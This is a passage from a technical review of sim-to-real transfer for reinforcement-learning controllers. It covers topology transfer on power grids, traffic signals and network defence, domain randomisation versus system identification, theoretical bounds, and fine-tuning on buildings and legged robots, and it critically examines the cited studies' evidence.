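Rewiring did so little harm partly because the cost formula multiplies the electricity price by the power of the batteries and does not include the layout of the lines. The layout can affect the savings only through the voltages that the policy reads and tries to control. On the 69-bus grid, all three kinds of graph network had smaller average voltage violations than the ordinary network in every rewired layout. The paper claims more broadly that graph networks consistently have *fewer* violations, but by its own count for the original 69-bus layout, one kind averaged 151 and the ordinary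 network 77. That kind had failed to learn in one of its five training runs.

Only the graph networks could move from one grid to the other, since the ordinary network's input has the wrong length.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy after transfer | Graph networks trained on the test grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 buses | 69 buses | about 30% | 53–59% |
| 69 buses | 34 buses | about 50%, but negative for one kind | 70–75% |

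A negative accuracy means that the policy made electricity more expensive than it would have been without battery control. Gao and colleagues infer from the better figure in the second row that policies trained on a larger grid generalise better. Two transfers are too few to establish this, and the grids differ in more than topology. The batteries on the 69-bus grid hold twice as much energy and have one and a half times the power. This difference can make a policy discharge at the wrong time even if it handles the new layout perfectly.

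### Traffic lights and computer networks

Policies transfer more easily when a good decision depends mainly on local conditions. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a policy trained on the road network of Qinzhou, a Chinese city, controlled a simulated network from another city, Lianyungang, without further training. Average delay was only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained on Lianyungang. The same policy serves every junction and uses only local measurements. Its role is also limited to setting the balance between two versions of max-pressure control, a conventional method that selects the signals by favouring movements with long queues behind them and free road ahead.

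Other traffic studies also suggest that a conventional component helps. *SelectLight* (2026) has a learned policy choose among signal plans that model predictive control generates in real time. When the researchers exchanged policies between two city networks, SelectLight lost less performance than two purely learned methods. *CROSS* (2026) reports that learned controllers can do badly on unseen road networks, while a rule-based controller that acts directly on the pressure at each junction remains robust. The study's new learned method narrowed this gap.

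A cyber-physical system depends on a computer network to carry its sensor readings and commands. Symes Thompson and colleagues trained a defender in Yawning Titan, a simplified simulator in which an attacker spreads from machine to machine. At each step the defender can restore one machine or make it harder to attack. The score is the fraction of machines that remain safe at each step, summed over 100 steps, so the maximum is 100. The defender's policy is a Transformer, a neural network that treats the machines as a set of any size and learns which of them to relate to each other.

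On random 10-machine networks, a policy trained at that size scored 93.8 on average. Without further training, policies trained on 20 and 40 machines averaged 93.8 and 92.8 on 10-machine networks. The worst episode scores differed more than the averages, at 91.0 for the policy trained on 10 machines and 16.1 for the one trained on 40. On 20-machine networks, the policy trained on 10 machines did as well as the one trained on 20 (96.3 and 96.2).

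This success is weak evidence that a policy could control an unfamiliar power grid, because the defender observes only whether each machine is compromised and how vulnerable it is, not how the machines are connected. A rule such as "restore a compromised machine" works on any layout, whereas the right switching action in a power grid depends on where the current will flow next. Symes Thompson and colleagues say the closest earlier work is a defender that Mern and colleagues built for an industrial control network, which also shares weights between machines of the same type.

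Dudman and Bull keep the number of actions fixed by describing each target in words. Their policy chooses among five actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate program finds the machine that fits the description. In a more detailed simulator than Yawning Titan, one such policy could defend network segments of different sizes and layouts.

Evidence from this field warrants caution. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) checked 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to computer security for 11 common methodological faults. They found an average of 5.8 faults per paper and at least two in every paper.

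### Does training on varied layouts help?

A policy that uses an ordinary neural network may be unable to learn from varied topologies. Symes Thompson and colleagues trained such a policy and a Transformer policy either on one fixed computer network or on a new random one in every episode. The Transformer learned in both cases, but the ordinary policy learned well on the fixed network and struggled when the layout kept changing, even though the number of machines stayed the same. For traffic signals, *Unicorn* (2025) reports that a policy designed for many kinds of junction adapted well after training on a single road network, and that joint training on several improved it further, particularly in complex networks with rapidly changing traffic.

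The power-grid experiments leave the question open. Gao and colleagues recommend training on varied layouts but trained each policy on only one. De Jong and colleagues included six outages in the training data of all their main networks, so their results don't show how a graph network would have performed with fewer or more. Their 80.7% result shows the value of training on the same outages that occur later. This is possible for planned maintenance and for single line failures, because a 20-line grid has only 20 of them. But the same grid has 190 pairs of lines, and any single or double outage can coincide with a split substation, so there are soon too many layouts for training to cover them all.

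## Is it better to randomise the simulator or to measure the real system?

Masses, friction coefficients and delays can take any value within a range, so training cannot cover every combination. Engineers usually either train a policy on many values, so that it copes with whatever the real ones turn out to be, or measure the physical system and train on the values they find. Randomising requires only computation, while measuring takes time on the hardware.

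### Training on an average of simulators

Domain randomisation starts from a probability distribution p over the simulator's uncertain parameters, written here as a list ξ. For a robot arm, p might let each mass vary by 20% around its data-sheet value. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw ξ from p and set up the simulator with it.
2. Run the policy for one episode.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters θ to raise the return.

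With J(θ, ξ) as the return of policy θ in simulator ξ, this procedure aims at the highest average:

maximise over θ: E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

Each draw of the simulator's parameters normally lasts a whole episode, because a real robot's mass doesn't change from step to step. According to *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), drawing new values at every step gives a controller that is robust mainly in an average sense.

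Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularised the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, where they randomised the appearance of simulated images but not the physics. Their object detector, trained only on unrealistic random textures, located real objects to within 1.5 cm. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the idea to masses, friction and other dynamics. The averaging criterion is older, and Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, trace a similar one to work by Vidyasagar in 2001.

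Randomising the simulator over a wider range makes training harder. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, warn that heavy randomisation can make training unstable enough to diverge. A common remedy is a curriculum, which starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy improves. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* describes such methods as heuristics and the optimisation problem as still open in general.

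### Training against the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average with the lowest return over a set U of possible systems:

maximise over θ: min over ξ in U of J(θ, ξ)

The probability of each system no longer matters, only whether U contains it. Searching the whole set after every update would take too long, so adversarial training uses a learned opponent. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) summarises robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a protagonist and an adversary train together in a zero-sum game. For a walking robot, the adversary might choose when and how hard to push it.

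An adversary that is too strong can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu's tests use a cooking video game in which the adversary rearranges the kitchen before play starts. They point out that a badly disrupted agent may never earn a reward, so it gets no signal about what to improve. To solve this, they first train the agent to act in the altered kitchen much as it did in the normal one, and only then resume reinforcement learning. The simulated Hopper's poor result after training under sensor attacks suggests that physical control can have the same problem.

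### Why both methods make a policy cautious

A policy that cannot tell which system it is controlling must use actions that are tolerable in every system it might be controlling. Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a stop line at 12 m/s. It can decelerate at up to 9 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one, so it needs at least 8 m or 24 m to stop, respectively. If it always starts braking 24 m before the line and decelerates at 3 m/s², it stops in time on both roads. But it takes 4 seconds to cover those 24 m, while on a dry road it could cover them in 2.7 seconds by braking at 9 m/s² over only the last 8 m.

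Worst-case training selects early braking whenever an overrun counts for more than the 1.3 seconds lost on dry roads, however rare wet roads are. Randomised training minimises the average loss, so its result also depends on how common wet roads are. If an overrun counts as a loss of 10 seconds and 10% of roads are wet, late braking loses 1 second on average and early braking 1.2, so randomised training selects late braking despite the overruns. With 20% wet roads, late braking loses 2 seconds and early braking about 1.1, so the policy brakes early on every road. For the one-number controller with b equal to 1 or 2.2, worst-case training selects k ≈ 0.63, which is nearly as cautious as the 0.55 that randomised training selects.

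The shuttle can avoid the compromise if it has a memory. It can tap the brakes well before the line, measure how quickly it slows, and then choose the right braking point for the road it is on.

### Fitting the simulator to recordings

System identification makes the same kind of test before training begins. Engineers record the states sᵢ of the real system together with the commands it received. They start the simulator in a recorded state, apply the same commands, and look for the parameters that bring the simulated states closest to the recorded ones:

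ξ̂ = the ξ that minimises Σᵢ ‖sᵢ(simulated with ξ) − sᵢ(recorded)‖²

For the shuttle, a single test is enough. If the speed falls from 12 to 11.1 m/s in 0.1 seconds, the brakes deliver 9 m/s². A robot has many more unknowns, and a computer has to search for their values. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that can calculate how the error changes with each parameter. The simulator in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) cannot do this, so the method tests batches of candidate values in parallel and centres each new batch on the most successful ones.

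Small errors accumulate over a long simulated run and can hide the effect of the parameters. Both teams therefore cut their recordings into clips and restart the simulator from the recorded state at the start of each clip. In the robot experiments of Sobanbabu and colleagues, very short clips missed slow effects and long ones became unstable. Clips of random length between 0.05 and 2 seconds led to the most accurate jumps.

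A parameter can be estimated from recordings only if it visibly affected the motion. Sobanbabu and colleagues mounted a 4.7 kg load on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, but their method estimated that the body had gained only 2.4 kg. It also raised its estimate of the body's resistance to rolling (its moment of inertia) from 0.025 to 0.391 kg m², more than the load could explain. They suspect that the robot did not roll and pitch enough during recording, so errors in several parameters could compensate for one another. Policies trained with these values still did better on the real robot than policies trained without them.

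### Ten measured runs against the whole plausible range

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden rod length of 1.5, stood in for the real system. An engineer without measurements would have guessed 1.0 for both. To estimate the hidden values, they applied random torques to the pendulum over several runs, added noise to the recorded speeds, and searched a 61 × 61 grid of masses and lengths for the combination that gave the best prediction.

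They then trained policies with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each episode, they drew the simulated pendulum's mass and length from a range around the estimate. They ran the finished policy on the hidden pendulum without further training. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Measured runs | Randomisation in training | Mean return |
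|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −771 |
| 0 | ±50% around the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Whole plausible range, 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | None | about −420 |
| 10 | None | −344 |
| 50 | None | −337 |
| 50 | ±50% around the estimate | about −516 |

Ten measured runs raised the return by 427 points (95% confidence interval 407 to 448), and another 40 runs added only 7. Without measurements, the best of the four bands around the guess reached −717, which was not significantly better than no randomisation. None of those bands included the true mass, which was more than 50% above the guess of 1.0. But randomising over the whole plausible range, which contained both true values, did no better. Once measurements existed, randomising over a ±50% band lowered the return by 165 to 198 points, and even a ±20% band lowered it by 18 to 35.

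The measurements were useful even though the resulting estimate was inaccurate. After 50 runs, it was still 0.64 from the true pair of values, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Rizvi and Tomar write that a few runs closed most of the transfer gap, but they measure the gap against the best result in their own experiment, which falls short of optimal control. They don't compare it with a policy trained on the true values.

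Measuring helped more when the guess was further from the true values. It gained only 29 points when the hidden mass was 1.5 and the length 1.2, but 377 when they were 2.5 and 2.0. In the second case, some randomisation helped significantly without measurements, because only a wide band came near the true values. The number of runs needed depended on sensor noise, rising from about five at half the original noise to close to fifty at twice the original.

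Rizvi and Tomar caution against extending this result too far. Their two simulators share the same equations, so some setting of the training simulator reproduces the target exactly, and only two parameters are unknown. Real machines have delays, complicated contacts and play in their gears, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce. The widest bands may also have done worse because they included pendulums that the motor could barely move, and because 75,000 training steps may have been too few for such varied conditions. The experiment therefore supports measuring the real system first when the simulator has the right parameters to fit.

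### Simulators that no setting can make right

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, studied cases in which no available simulator setting matches the target environment. Their method chooses settings by how well the resulting policy performs its task, rather than by how closely the simulator reproduces the target's motion. A second policy first learns, entirely in simulation, to raise, lower or keep each setting based on how the task policy behaves in a target environment. The team then runs the task policy a few times on the real system, uses the second policy to adjust the simulator, retrains the task policy in simulation, and repeats.

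They compared this with BayesSim, an identification method that infers a distribution of settings from recorded motion. The task was to swing up a simulated double pendulum whose parameters lay partly outside the range the training simulator allowed. A score of 0 is that of a policy trained on the whole range, and 1 is the best that any permitted setting could achieve.

| Target | Mismatch in motion, BayesSim | Mismatch in motion, AdaptSim | Task score, BayesSim | Task score, AdaptSim |
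|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 39.9 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In all four cases, BayesSim reproduced the motion more closely but produced the worse policy. When no simulator setting matches all of the motion, identification can use the limited adjustments available to match parts that hardly affect the task.

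These simulated targets used the same equations with more extreme parameter values, so the laboratory tests are more relevant to a simulator with the wrong physics. In one test, a robot arm had to slide a kitchen spatula under thin slices of imitation cucumber. BayesSim modelled a slice as a cylinder, which is roughly its real shape, and the resulting policy failed completely. AdaptSim modelled it as an ellipsoid, and its policy lifted the spatula later and succeeded 60% of the time. That figure is very uncertain because there were only five trials per type of food, and AdaptSim had no advantage with Brussels sprouts. When the arm had to push a bottle to a distant target, BayesSim underestimated the friction, so its policy pushed too gently.

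The study supports tuning a simulator for the task, but not broad randomisation. In its simulated pushing and scooping tests, a policy trained over the whole range scored lower than BayesSim for every target. There is better evidence for randomisation when the simulator's physics is wrong. Rizvi and Tomar report that Valassakis and colleagues found that applying random forces during training was competitive with adapting the policy online. A random force can stand in for an effect that has no parameter in the simulator, which may explain why it helps where varying the mass does not.

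### Measurements on legged robots

Sobanbabu and colleagues tested both approaches on real robots in the laboratory. The policies for the loaded Go2 had to jump 85 cm forwards, turn 135° in a jump, and follow commands for speed and body tilt. A Unitree G1 humanoid also had to follow speed commands. The baseline used the manufacturer's model plus the load and varied the body's mass by ±20%. The "wide" version varied it by ±40% and roughly doubled the other ranges. The table gives each policy's error relative to the baseline.

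| Task | Baseline | Wide randomisation | Identified from ordinary movements | Identified after targeted movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Turning jump | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Speed tracking | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Tilt tracking | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid speed tracking | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | – |

Wider randomisation made the forward jump 75% less accurate, while identification reduced its error by 40% at first and by 52% after the targeted movements. The team planned these movements using Fisher information, a statistical measure, to find commands whose effects would depend most strongly on the unknown parameters. The targeted movements helped most with the turning jump and also corrected the weakness in tilt tracking, where wide randomisation had beaten the first round of identification. The paper's headline improvement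 of 42–63% excludes tilt tracking, where the gain over the baseline was 27%.

The identified policies also trained with the baseline's ±20% variation in mass, so the comparison was between randomising alone and randomising combined with measurement. The fitted simulator also included a motor model in which torque levels off at high demand, by 20–26% near the limit, while the baseline and the wide version assumed ideal motors. In a separate test of motor models, the version fitted to each joint type reduced the forward-jump error by 45% compared with ideal motors. Some of the benefit therefore came from modelling this motor effect, which varying body mass could not have reproduced.

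Kovalev and colleagues obtained a large improvement from measuring a single motor. They removed it from a small two-legged robot, bolted it to a table with a rod as its load, and fitted its friction, damping and rotor inertia. In ten seven-second walks with each policy, the average distance in the commanded direction rose from 1.12 to 1.64 m, and the average unwanted rotation fell from 109° to 27°. But the baseline was weak, with no friction or damping in the joints, and neither policy was trained with randomisation. The experiment shows that measuring a motor is better than treating it as frictionless, but it does not show whether a sensible random range would have done as well.

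### What the theory guarantees

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that domain randomisation can succeed without any real data under certain conditions. The proof assumes M simulators with finite numbers of states and actions, one of which is exactly the real system. The policy must have a memory, and training must find the policy with the highest average return. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. A robot that cannot get up after a fall violates this last condition, and so does a grid simulation that ends with a blackout. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

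The quantity they bound is not the usual sim-to-real gap but how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy for the real system. Over an episode of H steps, the shortfall is at most

constant × D √(M³ H log(MH))

If the episode grows from 100 to 10,000 steps, the bound grows by slightly more than a factor of ten, so the permitted loss per step falls to little more than a tenth. A policy with memory can achieve this because it learns about the system early and uses that knowledge for the rest of the episode. Chen and colleagues show that, for some sets of simulators, no policy can avoid a shortfall that grows with √H. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the bound grows much more slowly, with powers of log H.

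The bound on the randomised policy's loss grows with the number of simulators, M. Chen and colleagues construct a policy that learns about the system as it acts and loses at most C in any of the M simulators. The randomised policy has the highest average return across the simulators, so its average loss is also at most C. Loss is measured against the best policy for each simulator and cannot be negative, so the loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

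When parameters vary continuously, the bound also requires the policy's return to change smoothly near the real system. Its main term is then divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Suppose ten parameters have uniform ranges and an engineer doubles each range for safety. The probability of a close draw falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the main term rises by at least that factor if nothing else changes. Such bounds are often loose, but the experiments also show a penalty for unnecessarily wide ranges.

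The poor result for the whole plausible range on the pendulum is consistent with the theory, because Rizvi and Tomar appear to have used standard soft actor-critic, which has no memory, so their policy could not accumulate evidence about the mass and length during an episode. There is also a more general gap between theory and practice. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all known bounds require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers can command any value in a range. The claim is slightly too strong, because Fujinami and colleagues had already analysed continuous actions for linear systems with quadratic costs, but it is still fair for most robots.

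### Narrowing the range as data arrive

Fujinami and colleagues' analysis bears on how wide the randomisation range should be. It compares three ways of designing a controller for a linear system after N experiments. The first treats the estimated parameters as exact. The second randomises over a confidence region, the set of parameters that remain plausible given the data. The third minimises the largest shortfall from optimal performance within that region. For all three, the bound on the shortfall eventually falls in proportion to 1/N. The first two match the best achievable rate up to a constant factor, but the bound for the third can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters.

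Worst-case design has the advantage when data are scarce, because it can keep a system stable when the estimate is rough. Fujinami and colleagues expect randomisation to fall between the other two methods in this respect. Their numerical experiments are consistent with this, but they have not proved it.

Rizvi and Tomar's bound for randomisation contains a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution. More data reduces this term only if the sampling range narrows as the estimate improves. The pendulum experiment used fixed percentage bands, so it is unsurprising that the widest one still did badly after 50 measured runs. They did not test a band that narrows with the data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a related approach that fits the sampling distribution to existing recordings before training. It criticises uniform randomisation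 for ignoring these recordings, an omission that contributes to bounds that grow with roughly the cube of the number of candidate simulators.

A confidence region describes uncertainty about the system when it was measured, not how the system may change later. The AWAKE policies eventually stopped working even though they had trained on the real beamline. None of the pendulum or robot experiments described here changed the target after measuring it, so they probably understate the value of a wider randomisation range for a machine that stays in service. The Go2's fitted model describes a robot carrying 4.7 kg. Once someone removes the load, the model's mass and balance are wrong, and the policy has to rely on whatever variation its training included.

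## How much does transfer learning recover, and at what cost in real data?

A policy may still not perform well enough on the physical system after engineers have randomised the simulator or fitted it to measurements. They can then continue training it there. Transfer learning reuses what a controller learned on one system, the source, to speed up learning on another, the target, where data is scarce. The source is often a simulator and the target the machine it imitates, but both can be real buildings.

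### What an engineer can carry over

The simplest thing to reuse is the policy network's weights. Many algorithms also train a value function, or critic, a second network that estimates the return that will follow an action. The policy learns by shifting towards actions with higher estimates, so engineers often copy both networks. They can also copy only the early layers, which turn raw readings into useful features, and train new final layers. *One for Many* (2020) does this for heating and cooling controllers, with a front end that suits any building and a back end for each particular one. Engineers can also add recorded transitions from earlier training to the new training data.

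Engineers usually pre-train the policy in simulation, copy its weights, freeze the layers they want to keep, and continue training the others on the target system at a lower learning rate. The low rate stops a few unusual measurements from overwriting much of what the policy has learned. Freezing more of the network reduces the data needed but also limits how far the policy can adapt. For example, *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) freezes a humanoid robot's whole policy network and adjusts only a short list of input numbers that describe the expected dynamics.

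### Three measures on one learning curve

In this invented example, a heating controller receives a daily score out of 100, and engineers compare a transferred policy with one that starts from random weights.

| Day on the target | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred policy | 60 | 70 | 78 | 82 | 84 | 84 |
| Trained from scratch | 10 | 25 | 45 | 70 | 86 | 90 |

At the first step, the transferred policy scores 50 points higher than the policy trained from scratch. It also reaches a threshold of 75 in 10 days, compared with 40. However, its final score is 6 points lower because it retains behaviour that suited the source. A study that stopped on day 20 would miss this disadvantage. The choice of threshold also matters, since the transferred policy never reaches 85. None of the three measures accounts for the resources used in pre-training.

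### Correcting the reward with a classifier

Fine-tuning changes the policy on the target. Another approach keeps most of the training in the simulator and uses target data to correct the reward. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called DARC. It lowers the reward for simulated transitions that would be unlikely on the real system, so the policy has less reason to exploit the simulator's errors. The corrected reward is r + Δr, with

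Δr = log p_real(s′|s,a) − log p_sim(s′|s,a)

Nobody knows these probabilities, but two classifiers can estimate their ratio. One sees the state, the action and the next state, and estimates the probability that the transition came from the real system. The other makes the same estimate from the state and action alone. Writing each estimate as odds, real to simulated, Bayes' rule gives

Δr = log odds(s, a, s′) − log odds(s, a)

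The subtraction is necessary because some actions may simply be more common in the real data, which says nothing about the dynamics.

For example, suppose a controller orders a battery to store 1 kWh. In the simulator, the stored energy rises by 1.0 kWh in 90% of cases and by 0.8 kWh in 10%. In the real battery, which loses more energy, the shares are 20% and 80%. If this order is also three times as common in the real data, the classifier that uses only the state and action gives odds of 3 that the data are real. For a rise of 1.0 kWh, the other classifier gives odds of 3 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.67, so Δr is log 0.67 − log 3 = −1.50. For a rise of 0.8 kWh, Δr is +2.08. The correction averages about −1.15 over the simulator's outcomes.

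This average can never be positive, so the method discourages actions whose results differ between simulator and reality, even if they would be worth taking in reality. The effect happens to be in the right direction for a lossy battery, which should be used less, but it could make the policy too cautious if the battery performs better than its model.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal on the real system if the best policy for that system earns a similar return in the simulator. Their proof also requires that every transition possible in reality be possible in the simulator. A simulator with a lossless battery and exact readings violates this condition, since a rise of 0.8 kWh never occurs in it.

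*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) applies a classifier of this type to a microgrid with a solar module, a load and a battery. The classifier reshapes the reward during training. A recurrent denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean signals from corrupted ones, cleans the sensor readings before the policy uses them. The autoencoder learns from data recorded during scheduled operation. The method needs no prior model of the plant, but both the classifier and the autoencoder need data from it.

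The method kept voltages within safe limits and cut energy costs by at most 2.6% when the battery's efficiency was 80%, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%, so the largest saving did not grow steadily with the mismatch. The "real" microgrid was very probably a second simulation, because the tests set the battery to three exact efficiencies and repeated them with ten random seeds. The results suggest that the method can handle battery losses and sensor errors that the researchers chose, but they do not measure a gain on a physical grid.

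### From one building to another

Transfer suits buildings because a city has thousands of them and few have a detailed simulator. Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2023), in *Online transfer learning strategy for enhancing the scalability and deployment*, trained a cooling controller for one simulated office, then moved it to others with different weather, electricity prices, occupancy and insulation. They copied the weights, added imitation learning, and let the controller adapt during a single episode on each target. In building studies, an episode usually lasts a whole heating or cooling season.

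On average, the transferred controller had 50% fewer temperature violations than a rule-based controller and 80% fewer than a policy that learned from scratch on the target. These averages imply that learning from scratch caused roughly two and a half times as many violations as the rule-based controller. The transferred controller's electricity savings ranged from 20% to 40%.

A policy pre-trained on a model of the target building did slightly better than the transferred one, but it requires building that model. The transfer was also fairly easy, since all the offices had the same geometry and cooling equipment. *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) has since tested online transfer in a real building, HiLo. Tests in real buildings are rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC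 Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which 11% of studies of learned building control had tested it in a real building.

Transferring only the learned features can bring a smaller benefit. In *Effective Cross-Building Transfer Learning for HVAC control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kadamala, Chambers and Barrett (2026) pre-trained part of a network to predict an expert controller's actions and the building's response, then fine-tuned a policy on top of it. In simulation, total reward rose by 1% to 12.76%.

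*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a large simulated benchmark, tested a policy trained on many single-zone houses on 100 new ones, without fine-tuning. Specialist policies, each trained on one of the 100 houses, did clearly better. Giving the general policy each house's floor area, construction year and equipment narrowed the gap. With or without this information, the general policy held the temperature near its target in most houses but failed in a few, while the specialists were consistent across all of them. An average over houses would hide these failures, and the benchmark does not test how much fine-tuning would repair them.

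### Ten to thirty minutes on a robot

Robots produce data much faster than buildings, and several teams have fine-tuned policies with real robot data. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a four-legged Unitree Go2 whose policy had been trained in simulation without them. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) loaded a 19 kg two-legged robot with 15 kg, and separately had it walk on an oiled plastic sheet. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) did more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. The table gives results on the physical robots.

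| Study | Task | Real data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuruhara and colleagues | Walk backwards in shoes | 30,000 steps, or 10 minutes | 33% of commanded speed | 83% |
| Dai and colleagues | Walk with a 15 kg load | About 30 minutes | 0 of 5 trials | 4 of 5 |
| Dai and colleagues | Walk on oil | About 30 minutes | 0 of 5 trials | 5 of 5 |
| As and colleagues | Grasp and lift a cube | About 10 minutes, including resets | Often failed to grasp | Almost always succeeded |

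The large gains come from small tests. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Tsuruhara and colleagues tested only one commanded speed, in one direction, which they chose because the shoes had reduced performance most there in simulation. Even without shoes, the real robot reached only 50% of the commanded speed under the original policy. Fine-tuning therefore corrected some of the original sim-to-real gap as well as the effect of the shoes.

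Their simulation covers more cases, 24 combinations of speed and direction. The shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67% of the barefoot level, and fine-tuning raised it to 93.5%, recovering about 80% of the loss. The team froze the original network, which has about 190,000 parameters, and trained only 5,560 new ones in two small modules. One scales and shifts the network's internal features, and the other adjusts the final action. Neither module changes the policy until fine-tuning begins.

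Freezing most of the network also appeared to make better use of the short training time. Across four other kinds of simulated footwear, the frozen policy with its modules averaged 107% of barefoot speed, while fine-tuning the whole network averaged 98%. This score measures only speed, so a result above 100% doesn't show that the robot followed commands better than the barefoot one.

Pre-training in simulation can also reduce the number of human demonstrations a robot needs. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm learned to move a chess king by imitating a human operator, without reinforcement learning. With 128 real demonstrations, a model pre-trained on simulated moves succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, while the same model without that pre-training succeeded in 2. With only 32 demonstrations, the pre-trained model succeeded 7 times, more than the other model did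 with 128.

### When the source is too different

Transfer is negative when it leaves a controller worse off than learning from scratch. In the one-number controller, a policy pre-trained with b = 1 has the gain k = 1. If the target's actuator is wired in reverse, so that b = −1, this gain doubles the error at every step, while an untrained controller with k = 0 would leave the error unchanged. Fine-tuning has to bring the gain back down to 0 before it can move towards the correct value of −1.

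Real differences are usually less extreme. Coraci and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues successfully transferred a cooling policy between buildings in similar climates, and that sharing only two of the network's five layers worked best. Gao and colleagues transferred graph networks between two power grids with different batteries, and one of the networks made electricity more expensive than it was with no battery control.

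A transfer method can also guard against a poor source controller. In *Adaptive transfer reinforcement learning (TRL) for cooling water systems*, Wang and Pang (2025) tested an adaptive method with various transferred controllers in simulation. Energy savings were 10% better than with learning from scratch, both at the start and after training converged. They report that the method reduced negative transfer and, unlike the transferred policy in the invented learning curve, did not settle at the level of a poor source controller. It also made the choice of source system matter less, which is useful because engineers may not know beforehand which buildings are alike.

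### How fine-tuning can ruin a working policy

A policy trained in simulation can perform reasonably well on a real robot at first and then get worse as it continues to learn. As and colleagues trace this to the critic, which learned its value estimates in the simulator. Some of those estimates are too high on the real robot, so the policy shifts towards the overrated actions. These lead to states where the critic's estimates are even less accurate. When the team updated the policy as often as the critic and at the same learning rate, performance did not improve on any of the three robots.

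To reduce the critic's error before each policy update, As and colleagues updated the critic 20 times. They also lowered the policy's learning rate, and all three robots then improved. If each update multiplies the critic's error by q, a fraction q^M remains after M updates. With an illustrative q of 0.9, 90% of the original error remains after one critic update and 12% after 20.

Older data also help. The team at first drew half of the training data from earlier runs, then reduced that share to zero because simulator data reflect the wrong physics. If no older data are available, the unchanged policy can collect data before learning begins. For the race car, 1,250 steps (about 21 seconds of driving) were enough. The four-legged robot used 5,000 steps, and the arm learned well without this preparation.

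Even successful fine-tuning can make the policy fail in the original conditions. Suppose wear halves the strength of the one-number controller's actuator to b = 0.5, and fine-tuning raises the gain to k = 2, which is ideal for the worn actuator. When a technician fits a new actuator with b = 1, each step multiplies the error by −1, so it never shrinks. The old gain of 1 would have removed the error in one step.

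Keeping a copy of the old policy prevents this loss, as long as someone notices when to switch back. The copy takes little storage in Tsuruhara and colleagues' design, because each kind of footwear needs only its own small modules around the same frozen network. The size of the loss is hard to judge from these robot studies, because they report performance in the new conditions and appear not to have retested the adapted policies in the old ones.

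### Learning without experimenting on the plant

Fine-tuning on hardware requires trying actions with uncertain results. To keep the Go2 within a 3-by-2-metre area, Tsuruhara and colleagues chose walking commands that led to points inside it, and the robot never left the area or needed an emergency stop. They caution that the method is not yet practical for footwear that causes frequent falls, because a person has to stand the robot up each time. In their simulations, the original policy had a fall rate of 55% with the four more difficult kinds of footwear. The largest simulated recoveries therefore come from the conditions where training on the real robot would be hardest. The experiments by As and colleagues also relied on people for resets and safety, while *Robot Trains Robot* uses a robot arm to protect the humanoid as it learns.

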